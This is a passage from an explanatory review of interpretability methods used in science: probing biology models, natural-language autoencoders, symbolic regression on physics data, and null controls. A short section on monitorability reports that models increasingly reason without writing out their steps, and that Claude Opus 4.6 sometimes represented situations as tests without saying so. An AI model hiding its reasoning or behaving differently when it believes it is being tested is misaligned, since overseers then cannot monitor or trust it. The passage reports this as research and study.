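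Goodfire then built a much simpler classifier from fragment lengths alone. It calculated seven statistics, such as the average length and the share of very short fragments, for each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates. It kept the 11 selected in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data, which came from 81 people. It then tested the classifier on 25 people from a different study.

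| Information used | AUC on 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment lengths | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methyl groups | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The length classifier probably does better than guessing, but with so few people, its advantage over the classifier based on methyl groups is uncertain. It scored only 0.51 on patients with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it does not simply detect any brain damage.

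The cause of the difference in lengths is also unknown. Sick cells may cut up their DNA differently, or the laboratories may have handled patients' blood differently from other people's. Goodfire acknowledges that its analysis can't distinguish biology from such artefacts. But anyone with blood samples can now test the idea by measuring fragment lengths, without access to Pleiades. Goodfire says that tests on larger groups are under way.

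### Cell models: related genes, but not what controls them

Geneformer and scGPT are cell foundation models, each trained on tens of millions of cells. Kendiukhov's autoencoders gave 82,525 active features for Geneformer's 18 layers and 24,527 for scGPT's 12. For each feature, he took the 20 genes that activated it most and checked whether they shared an entry in any of five databases more often than expected by chance. By this standard, 52% of Geneformer's features and 31% of scGPT's matched known biology. Typical features responded to genes for cell division or DNA repair.

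These shares are not comparable with the figure of under 20% for ESM-2, because sharing one of thousands of database entries is a different and probably easier test than marking the right places in a protein. Kendiukhov also overstates the evidence for superposition when he writes that Geneformer packs at least 82,525 concepts into 1,152 dimensions. He gets that total by adding up the features in 18 layers, each with its own 1,152 dimensions. Each layer has at most 4,608 features, or four per dimension, and Kendiukhov chose that limit in advance.

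The harder test was whether the features reflect which genes control which. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which researchers had turned down one gene at a time, including 48 genes for transcription factors, which are proteins that raise or lower the activity of particular other genes. If Geneformer had learned how genes control one another, turning down a transcription factor should change the features linked to its known target genes.

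Of the 100 genes tested, 92 changed at least one feature, so the model's activations did respond to most of them. But the changed features matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. If each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, we would expect two or three matches by luck. Kendiukhov then trained new autoencoders on a wider range of tissues, in case the first ones had been trained on too few cell types. The best result was 5 of 48, and most of those 5 factors were not among the original 3.

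He concludes that the fault lies in Geneformer and not in the autoencoder. That is plausible, but the test had little power, because a typical knockdown changed only two or three features and the database of targets lists just a fraction of the real ones. A second study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), also supports this conclusion. It removed features from both models, followed the effects through later layers, and found that they agreed with the direction of real changes in gene activity 56.4% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

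The likely reason is that these models learned from observations of cells, without interventions. Genes that are active together leave a pattern in such data whether one controls the other or a third gene controls both. A feature that represents only which genes are active together is enough to predict hidden values, just as coarse groupings of Othello boards were enough to predict legal moves.

Posner and colleagues use the contrast between protein and cell models to argue that, in general, examining a network's internals tells us about the network and not about the world. They add that it can't recover a mechanism the network didn't learn in training.

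The cell models support the second half of this argument. The Alzheimer's study shows how to work around the first half, by using a feature to suggest where to look and then measuring what is there directly. Fragment length became a serious candidate because it worked, to some extent, on new patients, and its role inside Pleiades would not have been enough by itself.

### When language models stop showing their work

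General language models seem easier to understand than protein models because they can write out their reasoning. A scientist who asks one for a proof or a hypothesis can often read how it got there, though this is becoming less dependable.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, reported on 2 December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. One test used mathematics problems that a model had to solve without writing any intermediate steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).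 The limit for the models tested earlier was about six minutes.

Anthropic has seen the same trend in its own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The institute's main concern is that a system might do something harmful unnoticed. For a scientist, the more ordinary consequence is getting a correct answer with no written reasoning to learn from. The model's activations are then the only record of how it reached the answer.

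### Translating activations into text

A sparse autoencoder doesn't name the features it finds in a language model, so somebody has to label them afterwards. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of features with ordinary English. The method uses two copies of the model, a verbaliser and a reconstructor. The verbaliser receives an activation vector h where a word would normally enter, and writes a short text z. The reconstructor reads only z and returns a vector ĥ. Training rewards the pair when ĥ is close to h.

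Nobody knows what a given activation means, so nobody can mark an explanation of it right or wrong. Anthropic instead counts an explanation as good if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations became more informative during training, and that they revealed, for example, a user's occupation that the model had inferred from context. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the explanations indicated that the model sometimes represented a situation as a test without saying so in its answer.

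The reward does not require the verbaliser's text to be true, because a text can identify an activation without describing it. If the verbaliser consistently writes "Greek poetry" whenever the activation encodes prime numbers, the reconstructor can learn the code, and the pair scores perfectly with a false explanation. The first stage of training makes such codes less likely, because the verbaliser starts by imitating Claude's summaries of the preceding text. But this also encourages it to guess what that text said instead of reporting how the model interpreted it.

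*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an early experiment by Chalnev in which a similar system's explanations could be used to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations. Much of the information that matched explanations to activations evidently did not help answer the questions a person would ask.

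Explanations also include invented details. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trace part of the problem to the reward, which depends on a single best guess at the activation. For example, one text might fit activations of −1 and +1 equally often, while another fits 0 three quarters of the time and −2 or +2 otherwise. The best guess is 0 for both, with an average squared error of 1, so both texts earn the same reward. Lek and colleagues instead train the verbaliser on the whole range of activations that fit a text. In three families of open models, this kept the benefits of the original method while slowing the growth of invented claims.

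It helps to check an explanation one claim at a time, as *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does. Its tests include artificial stories and marketplaces built from templates, where the researchers know exactly what an activation could contain. For real texts, the best available check is to change the prompt or the activations and see whether the explanation changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a model's apparent awareness of being tested. They made prompts more realistic and pushed the activations towards or away from awareness, and the explanations shifted as expected. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between a test and real use. That is good support for one claim in the explanation, but not for the sentences around it.

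Other tools give simpler but less detailed output. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The Jacobian lens produces single words. It estimates how small changes in a layer would affect later parts of the network, averages this over many positions in many texts, and uses the result to convert activations into the words they make more likely. Some positions add only noise to the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that filtering out much of this noise made the lens more reliable at revealing intermediate results in a model's reasoning, such as the answer to the first half of a two-part question. They ask readers to treat the finding like preliminary work shared at a lab meeting.

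In Anthropic's own assessment in December, Lindsey wrote that a full account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to obtain, but that describing internal activity in words was working well enough for the company to base some of its live monitoring on it. The team did not yet consider these tools dependable enough to be the main safeguard. A scientist can be less strict than someone guarding against harm, since a wrong translation of a hypothesis usually leads only to a failed experiment.

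### Teaching a new word

All of these translations use words that people already have. If Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim are right that machines use distinctions people don't make, some activations will have no good translation. They propose inventing new words and teaching them to both people and machines.

The researchers teach a language model a new word by adding it to the vocabulary and training only the list of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model stays unchanged, so it behaves as before when the word is absent. The training examples pair requests containing the word with the intended kind of answer. One word trained this way controlled the length of the model's answers, and another made repeated answers more varied.

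It is easy to check that these two words do what they should, because a program can count words or compare answers. People also already had both ideas. For a concept that only the model has, users would have to learn the word from examples, much as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's puzzles. The natural test would be to give them new examples and see whether they apply the word where the model does. Users can fail this test even when the word controls the model well, which would mean they can use the word to control the model but haven't learned the concept.

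## Turning a network into a formula by symbolic regression

A concept we have no word for may still have a formula, and symbolic regression can search for that formula in data or in part of a network. People can then work out the formula's consequences by hand and compare it with known laws.

### How the search works

A symbolic regression program stores each formula as a tree. For m₁m₂/r², the top of the tree is a division. One branch below it multiplies m₁ by m₂, and the other multiplies r by r. The formula has a length of 7, counting every operation and each appearance of a variable.

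There are too many trees to try them all. Ten symbols can form up to 10⁷ strings of length 7 and 10²⁰ of length 20, so the program imitates natural selection. It starts with a population of random formulas and keeps changing the better ones. A mutation alters one part of a tree, for example by turning a multiplication into an addition. Recombination swaps branches between two trees. For example, it might replace the m₁ in m₁/r² with the m₁m₂ from m₁m₂ + r, which gives m₁m₂/r². Short, accurate formulas tend to survive.

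Evolutionary search is poor at finding constants such as 9.81, so programs adjust those numerically. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl* (Cranmer, 2023) describes PySR, a widely available program that evolves several populations of formulas. It repeatedly changes the formulas, simplifies them and tunes their constants.

### Trading error against length

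A longer formula can nearly always fit a little better, so the program needs a rule for when to stop. One common rule compares the best formula at each length with the best shorter one:

score = (ln(old error) − ln(new error)) / (new length − old length).

Here is a constructed example.

| Formula | Length | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁/r | 3 | 0.50 | – |
| m₁m₂/r² | 7 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| m₁m₂/r² + 0.01r | 11 | 0.009 | 0.03 |

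Going from length 3 to length 7 divides the error by 50. This lowers the natural log of the error by ln 50, or about 3.91, which is about 0.98 for each of the four added units. The next four units reduce the error by only a tenth, which lowers its log by about 0.03 per unit. The program therefore selects the length-7 formula, m₁m₂/r², although the longest formula has the lowest error.

The rule works well in practice, but its result depends on how people count a formula's length. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues counted a logarithm as three units and an addition as one in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020). Counting differently could have led them to choose another formula.

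### Why researchers train a network first

Symbolic regression struggles when there are many inputs. Suppose a quantity z depends on 100 measurements through

z = f(g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₁₀₀)),

and that finding either f or g takes a search through a billion formulas. Searching for both at once means trying every combination, or 10¹⁸ formulas. Cranmer and colleagues avoid this by first training a network with one part for f and another for g. They can then fit a formula to each part separately, which takes only two billion tries.

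This works only if the network's parts match the structure of the problem. Cranmer and colleagues used a graph network to model particles that push and pull on one another. One part takes two particles and returns a list of numbers called a message. The network adds up the messages each particle receives, and another part computes the particle's acceleration from the sum. Newtonian mechanics has the same structure, because the forces on a body add up and their sum determines its acceleration.

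However, the messages don't have to represent forces. Cranmer and colleagues trained graph networks, whose messages each contained 100 numbers, on simulated particles with known force laws. In some networks they also penalised large messages, which pushed most of the 100 numbers towards zero. They then scored how well a weighted sum of the true force's components could reproduce the main numbers in the messages, with 1 being a perfect match.

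| Simulated force | Prediction error, no penalty | Prediction error, penalty | Match with force, no penalty | Match with force, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attraction proportional to 1/r, in two dimensions | 0.077 | 0.079 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Springs, in two dimensions | 0.047 | 0.045 | 0.032 | 1.000 |
| Electric charges, in three dimensions | 1.2 | 0.94 | 0.013 | 0.002 |

In the first two rows, the penalty made meaningless messages represent forces while hardly changing prediction accuracy. For the electric charges, it improved the predictions, but the messages still looked nothing like forces. Cutting each message to three numbers, one for each dimension of space, raised the match to 0.980. If the force were unknown, nobody could compare the messages with it, and the prediction error would not show whether they were worth fitting a formula to.

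The choice of parts also matters. When Cranmer and colleagues built a network that adds up energies instead of forces, symbolic regression correctly gave the energy of two charges as proportional to q₁q₂/r.

### A formula for dark matter

They also tried a problem with no known answer. Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe and gathers in clumps called halos, where galaxies form. The task was to predict how much denser than average the universe is at a given halo, from the properties of that halo and its neighbours. The data came from a simulated universe with 215,854 halos.

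The trained network's messages contained only one informative number. Symbolic regression on the network's parts gave

δᵢ = C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ), where eᵢ = Σ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇).

Here δᵢ is the excess density at halo i, Mᵢ is the halo's mass, rᵢⱼ is its distance from halo j, the sum runs over halo i's neighbours, and the Cs are fitted constants. Heavier and closer neighbours count for more, as one would expect.

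The formula's average error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula scientists designed by hand. The handmade formula was easy to beat because it has three fitted constants instead of seven, and it adds up all the mass within a fixed distance and ignores everything beyond. The four extra constants are unlikely to have helped through overfitting, since there were so many halos, but a handmade formula with a gradual cutoff would have been a fairer comparison.

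When Cranmer and colleagues removed the densest 20% of the halos and repeated the whole procedure, they got a formula of the same form.

| | Error on training halos | Error on the denser halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula extracted from it | 0.081 | 0.089 |

The network did better than the formula on familiar halos and much worse on the denser ones. The formula has only seven constants to adjust, so it had less room to fit peculiarities of the training halos. The result is good evidence that a formula can extrapolate better than the network it came from, although it comes from one test on one simulation. Cranmer and colleagues could not fully explain the formula and left its interpretation for later work.

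### Recovering gravity and the masses of planets

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied the method to the solar system. They used the positions of 31 bodies (the Sun, the planets and the larger moons) at half-hour intervals, with thirty years of data for training and three for validation.

Lemos and colleagues did not give the network any masses. Each body instead had one adjustable number, and the network divided the total force on the body by this number to get its acceleration. The force and the masses therefore had to be learned together during training. Doubling every force and every mass leaves the accelerations unchanged, so the accelerations alone could not set the scale of the masses. Lemos and colleagues set it by fixing the Sun's number at 1.

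PySR then tested more than 100 million formulas on examples of the forces that the network had learned. The winner had the form

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³,

where **r** is the displacement between the two bodies and r its length. This is Newton's law, since **r**/r³ has the size 1/r².

The masses fitted with the network were wrong by 9.1% on average. Lemos and colleagues then replaced the network's force with the formula and fitted the masses again, which reduced the average error to 1.6%. Orbits calculated with the formula and these masses were about as accurate as those calculated with Newton's law and the true masses. The network's orbits drifted away within months as small errors accumulated.

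The network still estimated the masses of Mercury and Venus poorly. A planet's acceleration towards the Sun is GM/r², where M is the Sun's mass, so it doesn't depend on the planet's own mass. The data reveal a planet's mass only through its pull on other bodies, and Mercury and Venus have no moons. Tracking a spacecraft as it flew past either planet would help, but a better search would not help much.

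Two things made the task easier than Newton's. Lemos and colleagues built in his second and third laws of motion, that force equals mass times acceleration and that two bodies pull on each other equally. The orbit network that yielded five different wrong force laws did not have these laws built in. The positions also came from NASA's HORIZONS service, which already uses the law of gravity to calculate orbits that fit the observations, so the data were much cleaner than raw telescope measurements.

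### New physics in a dusty plasma

A dusty plasma, such as the rings of Saturn or the smoke of some wildfires, is an ionised gas containing charged dust particles. Ions streaming past a particle leave a wake that acts on other particles, so one particle can attract another that repels it. Newton's third law doesn't hold for these effective forces, so researchers can't build the law into a network.

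Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues studied groups of 9 to 18 tiny plastic particles in argon plasma (*Physics-tailored machine learning reveals unexpected physics in dusty plasmas*, 2023; journal version 2025). They recorded each particle's position 200 times a second and trained three networks together. One learned the force between two particles, one the force from the surroundings, and one the drag from the gas. Each network received different inputs, which made it hard for one to learn a force meant for another. According to Emory University's *AI Reveals Unexpected New Physics in Dusty Plasma* (2025), the team needed more than a year of weekly meetings to find this structure, but the finished model runs on a desktop computer.

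In all five experiments, the three forces together accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the particles' acceleration on test data. This shows only that the total is right, because an error in the drag could cancel an error in the other forces. Yu and colleagues therefore calculated each particle's mass twice, once from its drag and once from its interactions with other particles, and the two sets of masses agreed.

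They did not search for a new formula. They took a standard one for particles at the same height,

F = (A/ρ)(1/ρ + 1/λ) e^(−ρ/λ),

and fitted it to the forces that the network had learned. Here ρ is the distance between the particles, A depends on their charges, and λ is the screening length, which sets how quickly the plasma hides one charge from another. Physicists had usually assumed that λ depends only on the plasma. In the fits it was almost three times as long for some pairs of particles as for others, and it grew with their size.

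The usual assumption that a particle's charge is proportional to its radius also failed. Under that assumption, charge grows as the cube root of mass, or mass to the power 0.33. The fitted power ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and rose with the gas pressure. At a power of 0.80, a particle with eight times the mass has about 5.3 times the charge, instead of twice the charge.

Even with these changes, the standard formula visibly failed to match the network's forces at some distances. Yu and colleagues warn that the fitted charges and screening lengths must be interpreted carefully, because the wakes affect both. The study therefore gives strong evidence against the simple assumptions but weaker evidence for any particular replacement. The discovery came from seeing that supposed constants changed, which a researcher who checked only how well the formula fitted might have missed.

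### Reading the structure first: atomic nuclei

With nuclei, researchers looked at how a network arranged its internal numbers before they tried to extract a formula. The binding energy of a nucleus is the energy needed to pull it apart into protons and neutrons. A formula from 1935 estimates it fairly well from the number of protons Z, the number of neutrons N and their total A:

E = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C (Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z).

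The first term, called the volume term, grows with every added particle. The next three subtract energy for particles at the surface, for protons repelling one another, and for unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. The last, the pairing term, depends on whether Z and N are even or odd, because protons and neutrons tend to form pairs.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (*From Neurons to Neutrons*, 2024) trained networks on up to ten properties of 3,363 nuclei. Each network receives every value of the proton number Z or neutron number N as a separate token and learns a vector for each token during training. The researchers examined these vectors using principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most.

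The vectors formed a spiral with the numbers in order along it and the even numbers separate from the odd ones. Kitouni and colleagues tested what the spiral does by changing its shape and rerunning the network. Stretching it shifted the predicted energies by a constant amount, which they compare to the volume term. All the networks fitted their training data closely, but those that kept the numbers in better order made better predictions for new nuclei.

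They then examined the last layer before the output. The network's prediction is a weighted sum of that layer's activations, so each principal component adds a separate term to the predicted energy. One component rose steadily with Z and N, like the volume term. Another alternated between even and odd numbers, like the pairing term. A third looked like a staircase and resembled a correction from the later shell model of the nucleus, in which nuclei with certain "magic" numbers of protons or neutrons are especially stable. The 1935 formula has no similar term.

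Principal component analysis can produce waves from data that contain none, so a spiral alone would be weak evidence. Kitouni and colleagues point out that a few components preserved most of the network's accuracy and that the patterns did not look like the known artefacts. The matches between components and theoretical terms are less secure, because there were many of each to compare and some pairs could look alike by chance. The staircase is harder to dismiss, but they recognised it only because physicists already had the shell model.

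Symbolic regression on the network's last layer gave a formula that predicted binding energies better than the 1935 formula but was harder to interpret. Fitting a formula directly to the data worked less well, so the network had split the problem into pieces that helped the search. Physicists still learned more from looking at those pieces than from the final formula.

*Bridging Ab Initio Symmetries and Global Nuclear Masses with Interpretable Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to avoid having to extract a formula from a trained network. One of its models adds up terms that physicists chose from the symmetries of nuclei, and the network learns only how much weight to give each term for a given Z and N. The trained model is itself a readable formula, but it can contain only the terms the physicists chose.

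### Networks made of curves

A Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN) is also meant to be readable from the start. Instead of a fixed function inside each unit, it has an adjustable curve on each connection, and the units only add. The idea comes from a theorem that any continuous function of several variables on a bounded region can be built from continuous functions of one variable and addition. For example, multiplication is

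xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)².

A KAN can therefore multiply by forming x + y and x − y, passing each through a curve shaped like a parabola, and adding the results. Halverson (2026) explains in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* that a researcher can plot the learned curves and often replace them with familiar functions, which turns the whole network into a formula. *Kolmogorov-Arnold networks in nuclear binding energy prediction* (2024) applied KANs to the binding energies that Kitouni and colleagues studied, partly in the hope of obtaining formulas.

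The theorem guarantees only that the curves are continuous, so they could be too irregular for any short formula. They are also not unique. For positive numbers, xy is also e^(ln x + ln y), so a second KAN could multiply just as well using logarithms and an exponential. Someone who saw only one of these networks might conclude that squares, or logarithms, were essential to the problem.

### Has the program found the formula or remembered it?

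Some newer systems use a language model to propose formulas, which a program then tests against data. This can save much of the search, because the model has learned what physics formulas tend to look like. But it can also recall many of the answers. A common set of test problems comes from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, and those formulas probably appear many times in the model's training data.

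*LLM-SRBench* (2025) reports signs that models answer from memory. On the Feynman problems, the error tended to drop suddenly, whereas a system working towards an answer should improve gradually. The benchmark therefore offers 239 problems that are harder to answer from memory. Some are known laws rearranged to give a different quantity, as one could rewrite F = Gm₁m₂/r² as r = √(Gm₁m₂/F). The other 128 problems, according to *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), combine known scientific terms with invented but plausible ones.

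Even these problems don't rule out recall. *A-SR* (2026), which uses a language model in this way, notes that a rearranged formula can still look familiar and that a problem's description can give hints. The invented terms are the better safeguard, since no textbook contains the complete answer.

PySR's benchmark tests whether a program can recover historical scientific equations from original and synthetic data. A program without a language model can't recall those equations, though people who know the answer can still help it by choosing suitable variables and operations.

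Recalling a known formula is a problem mainly when someone wants to measure how well a system can make discoveries. A scientist with new data may be happy to learn that an old formula fits.

### Where the method fails

Several formulas often fit the same data equally well. For small x, sin x is close to x − x³/6. At x = 0.5 they differ by less than 0.0003, so ordinary measurements could not tell them apart. At x = 3, sin x is 0.14 and the other formula gives −1.5. Data from outside the original range would therefore distinguish them, as with the two rules for falling objects. In other cases the difference is harmless. Lemos and colleagues found a formula more complicated than Newton's law whose predicted orbits overlapped perfectly with those of a simpler candidate. Algebra can show whether two such formulas are the same law written differently.

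A formula for a network's internal variables may also describe a mixture of familiar quantities, as it did for the pendulum. For the springs, Cranmer and colleagues obtained a message close to

(0.60Δx + 1.36Δy)(1 − 1/r),

where Δx and Δy are the horizontal and vertical distances between two particles. The true force has a horizontal component proportional to Δx(1 − 1/r) and a vertical one proportional to Δy(1 − 1/r). The message is thus 0.60 of one plus 1.36 of the other. It is easy to recognise for anyone who knows how springs work, but someone who didn't might wonder why nature prefers 0.60 and 1.36.

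The same problem occurs with gravity in *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024), where a network described a falling body by mixtures of its distance and velocity. The paper also notes that an earlier method could determine a hidden variable only up to a power. If a network stores m² where a physicist would use m, the extracted formula will contain a square root that has no physical meaning. Researchers can remove some of this ambiguity by tying a variable to something they can measure.

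Noise can also mislead the search. If the errors in the earlier constructed example are root-mean-square errors, adding independent measurement noise of 0.4 raises those of the first two formulas to about 0.64 and 0.40. The score for m₁m₂/r² then falls from 0.98 to 0.12. That formula still scores highest on average, but with few data points a wrong formula could easily score higher by fitting the noise.

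The problem is worse when researchers need accelerations and can measure only positions. The simplest estimate of acceleration uses three positions in a row:

(x(t + Δt) − 2x(t) + x(t − Δt)) / Δt².

At 200 measurements a second, an error of one micrometre in the middle position changes the result by 0.08 metres per second squared. Yu and colleagues avoided this by averaging each particle's acceleration over a short time, with more weight on the middle. If the weight w and its rate of change are both zero at the ends, then

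∫ x″ w dt = ∫ x w″ dt,

where two primes mean a second derivative in time. The right-hand side needs only the measured positions and the second derivative of w, which the researchers know exactly because they chose w. They found this step necessary for their results.

Some networks may have no short formula. A rule that takes ten yes-or-no inputs and returns yes or no has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, such rules. An alphabet of 20 symbols allows at most about 10⁵² formulas of length 40, so almost none of the rules can have a formula that short. Nature's regularities are not a random sample of all possible rules, and physicists have found short formulas for many of them. But Kitouni and colleagues accept that some highly non-linear problems may have no interpretable model, and such problems seem likely in biology, where evolution has produced many exceptions.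 A search will still return the best short formula it finds, and the only warning may be that the error falls slowly as the formulas get longer.

### Is a short formula an explanation?

The review *Interpretable Scientific Discovery with Symbolic Regression* (2022) treats a model as interpretable if it is written as an equation, because people can then trace how each input affects the output. This reasoning has merit, since a student can differentiate Newton's law by hand and check its units, which nobody can do with a million weights. Lemos and colleagues add that a formula can connect with existing theories, which are also formulas. Anyone can also see what a formula predicts for extreme cases, and so where to test it.

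But people can trace a calculation without knowing why it works. Some of the wrong force laws recovered from the orbit network were very short but explained nothing. Even an accurate formula may depend on fitted constants with no known meaning, as the one for dark matter does. A formula's length also depends on which operations people allow. If sine counts as one operation, sin x is very short, but approximating it well with arithmetic alone takes many terms.

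Kepler's third law is a useful example of a formula that is short, accurate and incomplete. If T is a planet's year in Earth years and a its average distance from the Sun in astronomical units, then T² = a³. This fits every planet very well, and a search would find it easily. For Jupiter's moon Io it gives an orbit of 1.3 hours, when the real one takes 42. Newton's version,

T² = 4π²a³ / (GM),

shows what is missing, which is the mass M of the body at the centre. All the planets orbit the same Sun, so in their data M never changes, and no search through those data alone could have discovered that it matters.

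## Testing whether a recovered concept is real

Kepler's third law is a real but incomplete regularity, whereas some recovered concepts are not real at all. Testing a concept vector, feature or formula therefore involves checking whether it could be an accident of the search, whether the network uses it or only represents it, and whether it corresponds to anything in nature.

### Is the pattern more than chance?

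In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis picked out parts of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan covers many small regions, so some can appear to respond by chance, and the researchers had not corrected for this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that studies of neural networks often make similar mistakes.

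Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 10,000 features and a database has 400 annotations, which makes 4 million pairs. If an unrelated pair passes the test for a match one time in 1,000, about 4,000 pairs will match by chance. About a third of the features will have at least one such match, because 1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33. Someone could report that 3,300 features match known biology even if every match were due to chance.

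One remedy is to make the test strict enough that only 0.05 false matches are expected among the 4 million pairs, which requires a false-match rate of 0.05 / 4,000,000, or about one in 80 million, for each pair. This also rejects many real but weak matches. Another remedy is to repeat the test on new data, where only about four of the 4,000 chance matches will pass again. Neither remedy helps if unrelated pairs match for a systematic reason, such as a feature and an annotation both tending to occur near the ends of proteins.

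Researchers can also test a concept by generating new data. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, used an image generator to test proposed labels for single units in image networks. For one unit, two labels fit the photographs that activated it most: "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". Generated pictures of curly coats activated the unit 98% of the time, compared with 26% for generated pictures of beards.

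#### Networks with random weights

An untrained network is a good control because it has learned no concepts. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a language model with random weights that processed 300 sentences from film reviews. A probe on its activations could still predict, with some success, whether a review was positive.

A random layer scrambles its input but usually doesn't destroy the information in it, so reviews with different words still produce different activations. A probe can learn which activations go with words like "awful", even though the network was never trained. Researchers should therefore compare a probe's accuracy with its accuracy on a random network, as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero, as well as with chance.

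#### Control tasks

A flexible probe may also learn the property itself, relying little on the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. They also gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed label, chosen at random from the same 45 labels used for parts of speech, so "cat" might always be 7 and "ran" always 31. ELMo can't have learned these random labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. They call the probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the random labels its selectivity.

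| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on parts of speech. But the probe with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes.

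Selectivity also depends on the network being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when the probes read an untrained model, presumably because words were harder to recognise there. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) adds that a probe can predict random labels just by memorising each word's label, whereas a word's real label can change with context, as when "love" is a noun in one sentence and a verb in another. Selectivity is therefore better for choosing between probes on one layer than for comparing layers.

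The best controls break only the relationship being tested. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to separate a language model's successful internal states from its failed ones. Success was more common at some positions in the text than at others, so a probe could have scored well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 real probes beat these controls, by an average AUC of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

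#### Why passing a null control is not enough

A null control is a run of the same analysis where there is nothing to find. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) proposes measuring, for any test of a discovery, how often it accepts empty candidates, how often it accepts genuine ones, and how often independent evidence supports what it accepts.

A simple example comes from physics. To simplify a complicated system, researchers look for a few variables whose future values can be predicted from their current ones. Replacing every state of the system with the number zero makes this prediction perfect, because the next value is always zero too, but the resulting description contains no information about the system. This all-zero description passed the usual test on 124 of 129 published chaotic systems and failed on the other five only for numerical reasons.

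A further test checks whether the simplified description preserves quantities chosen in advance, and it rejected the zero every time. On 24 constructed systems, the two tests together accepted all 24 correct descriptions and none of the 72 empty ones. When a program had to find the description itself, only 17 of 24 passed.

The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on two layers from each of two small language models. They labelled each feature with a token that tended to come next when the feature was active, and accepted the label if that token was more than four times as common there as elsewhere. This test rejected all 16 null features, such as random directions, but still accepted many doubtful candidates.

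They then took the 600 features with the strongest labels and removed each one in turn from the model's activations. If a feature helps to predict its token, removing it should harm predictions of that token more than others. The researchers calculated

S = (ΔL_token − ΔL_other) / (standard error of the difference),

where ΔL is the increase in prediction error, and counted a label as supported if S was above 1.96 and ΔL_token was positive. Of the 405 features they could compare with controls, 45% passed. Only 0.5% of the control features did, although these were about equally active and differed only in their labels. So the labels contained real information, but more than half had no support from this test.

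To check whether the removal test had missed real effects, the researchers tried it on directions they had built to affect a chosen token. In the larger model, these directions often had the wrong effect, so failing the test there means little. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the built directions but supported only 40% of the features. The test's insensitivity probably explains only part of that gap, though a direction built to have an effect may be easier to detect than an ordinary feature. Across both models, activating features where they were normally inactive supported 65% of them, and 70% passed at least one of the two tests. The percentage of features that count as "real" depends on what a feature is supposed to do.

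### Does the network use it?

Removing a feature is an intervention, a deliberate change to a network's activations to see what follows. Let h be a layer's activations and v a concept vector of length 1. Removing the concept gives

h − (h · v)v,

and strengthening it gives

h + αv,

where α sets the strength. If h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), removal gives (0, 4), and strengthening by 2 gives (5, 4). The rest of the network then runs on the new numbers. If v represents plural subjects, removing it should make a language model worse at choosing between "is" and "are" but leave most other answers alone.

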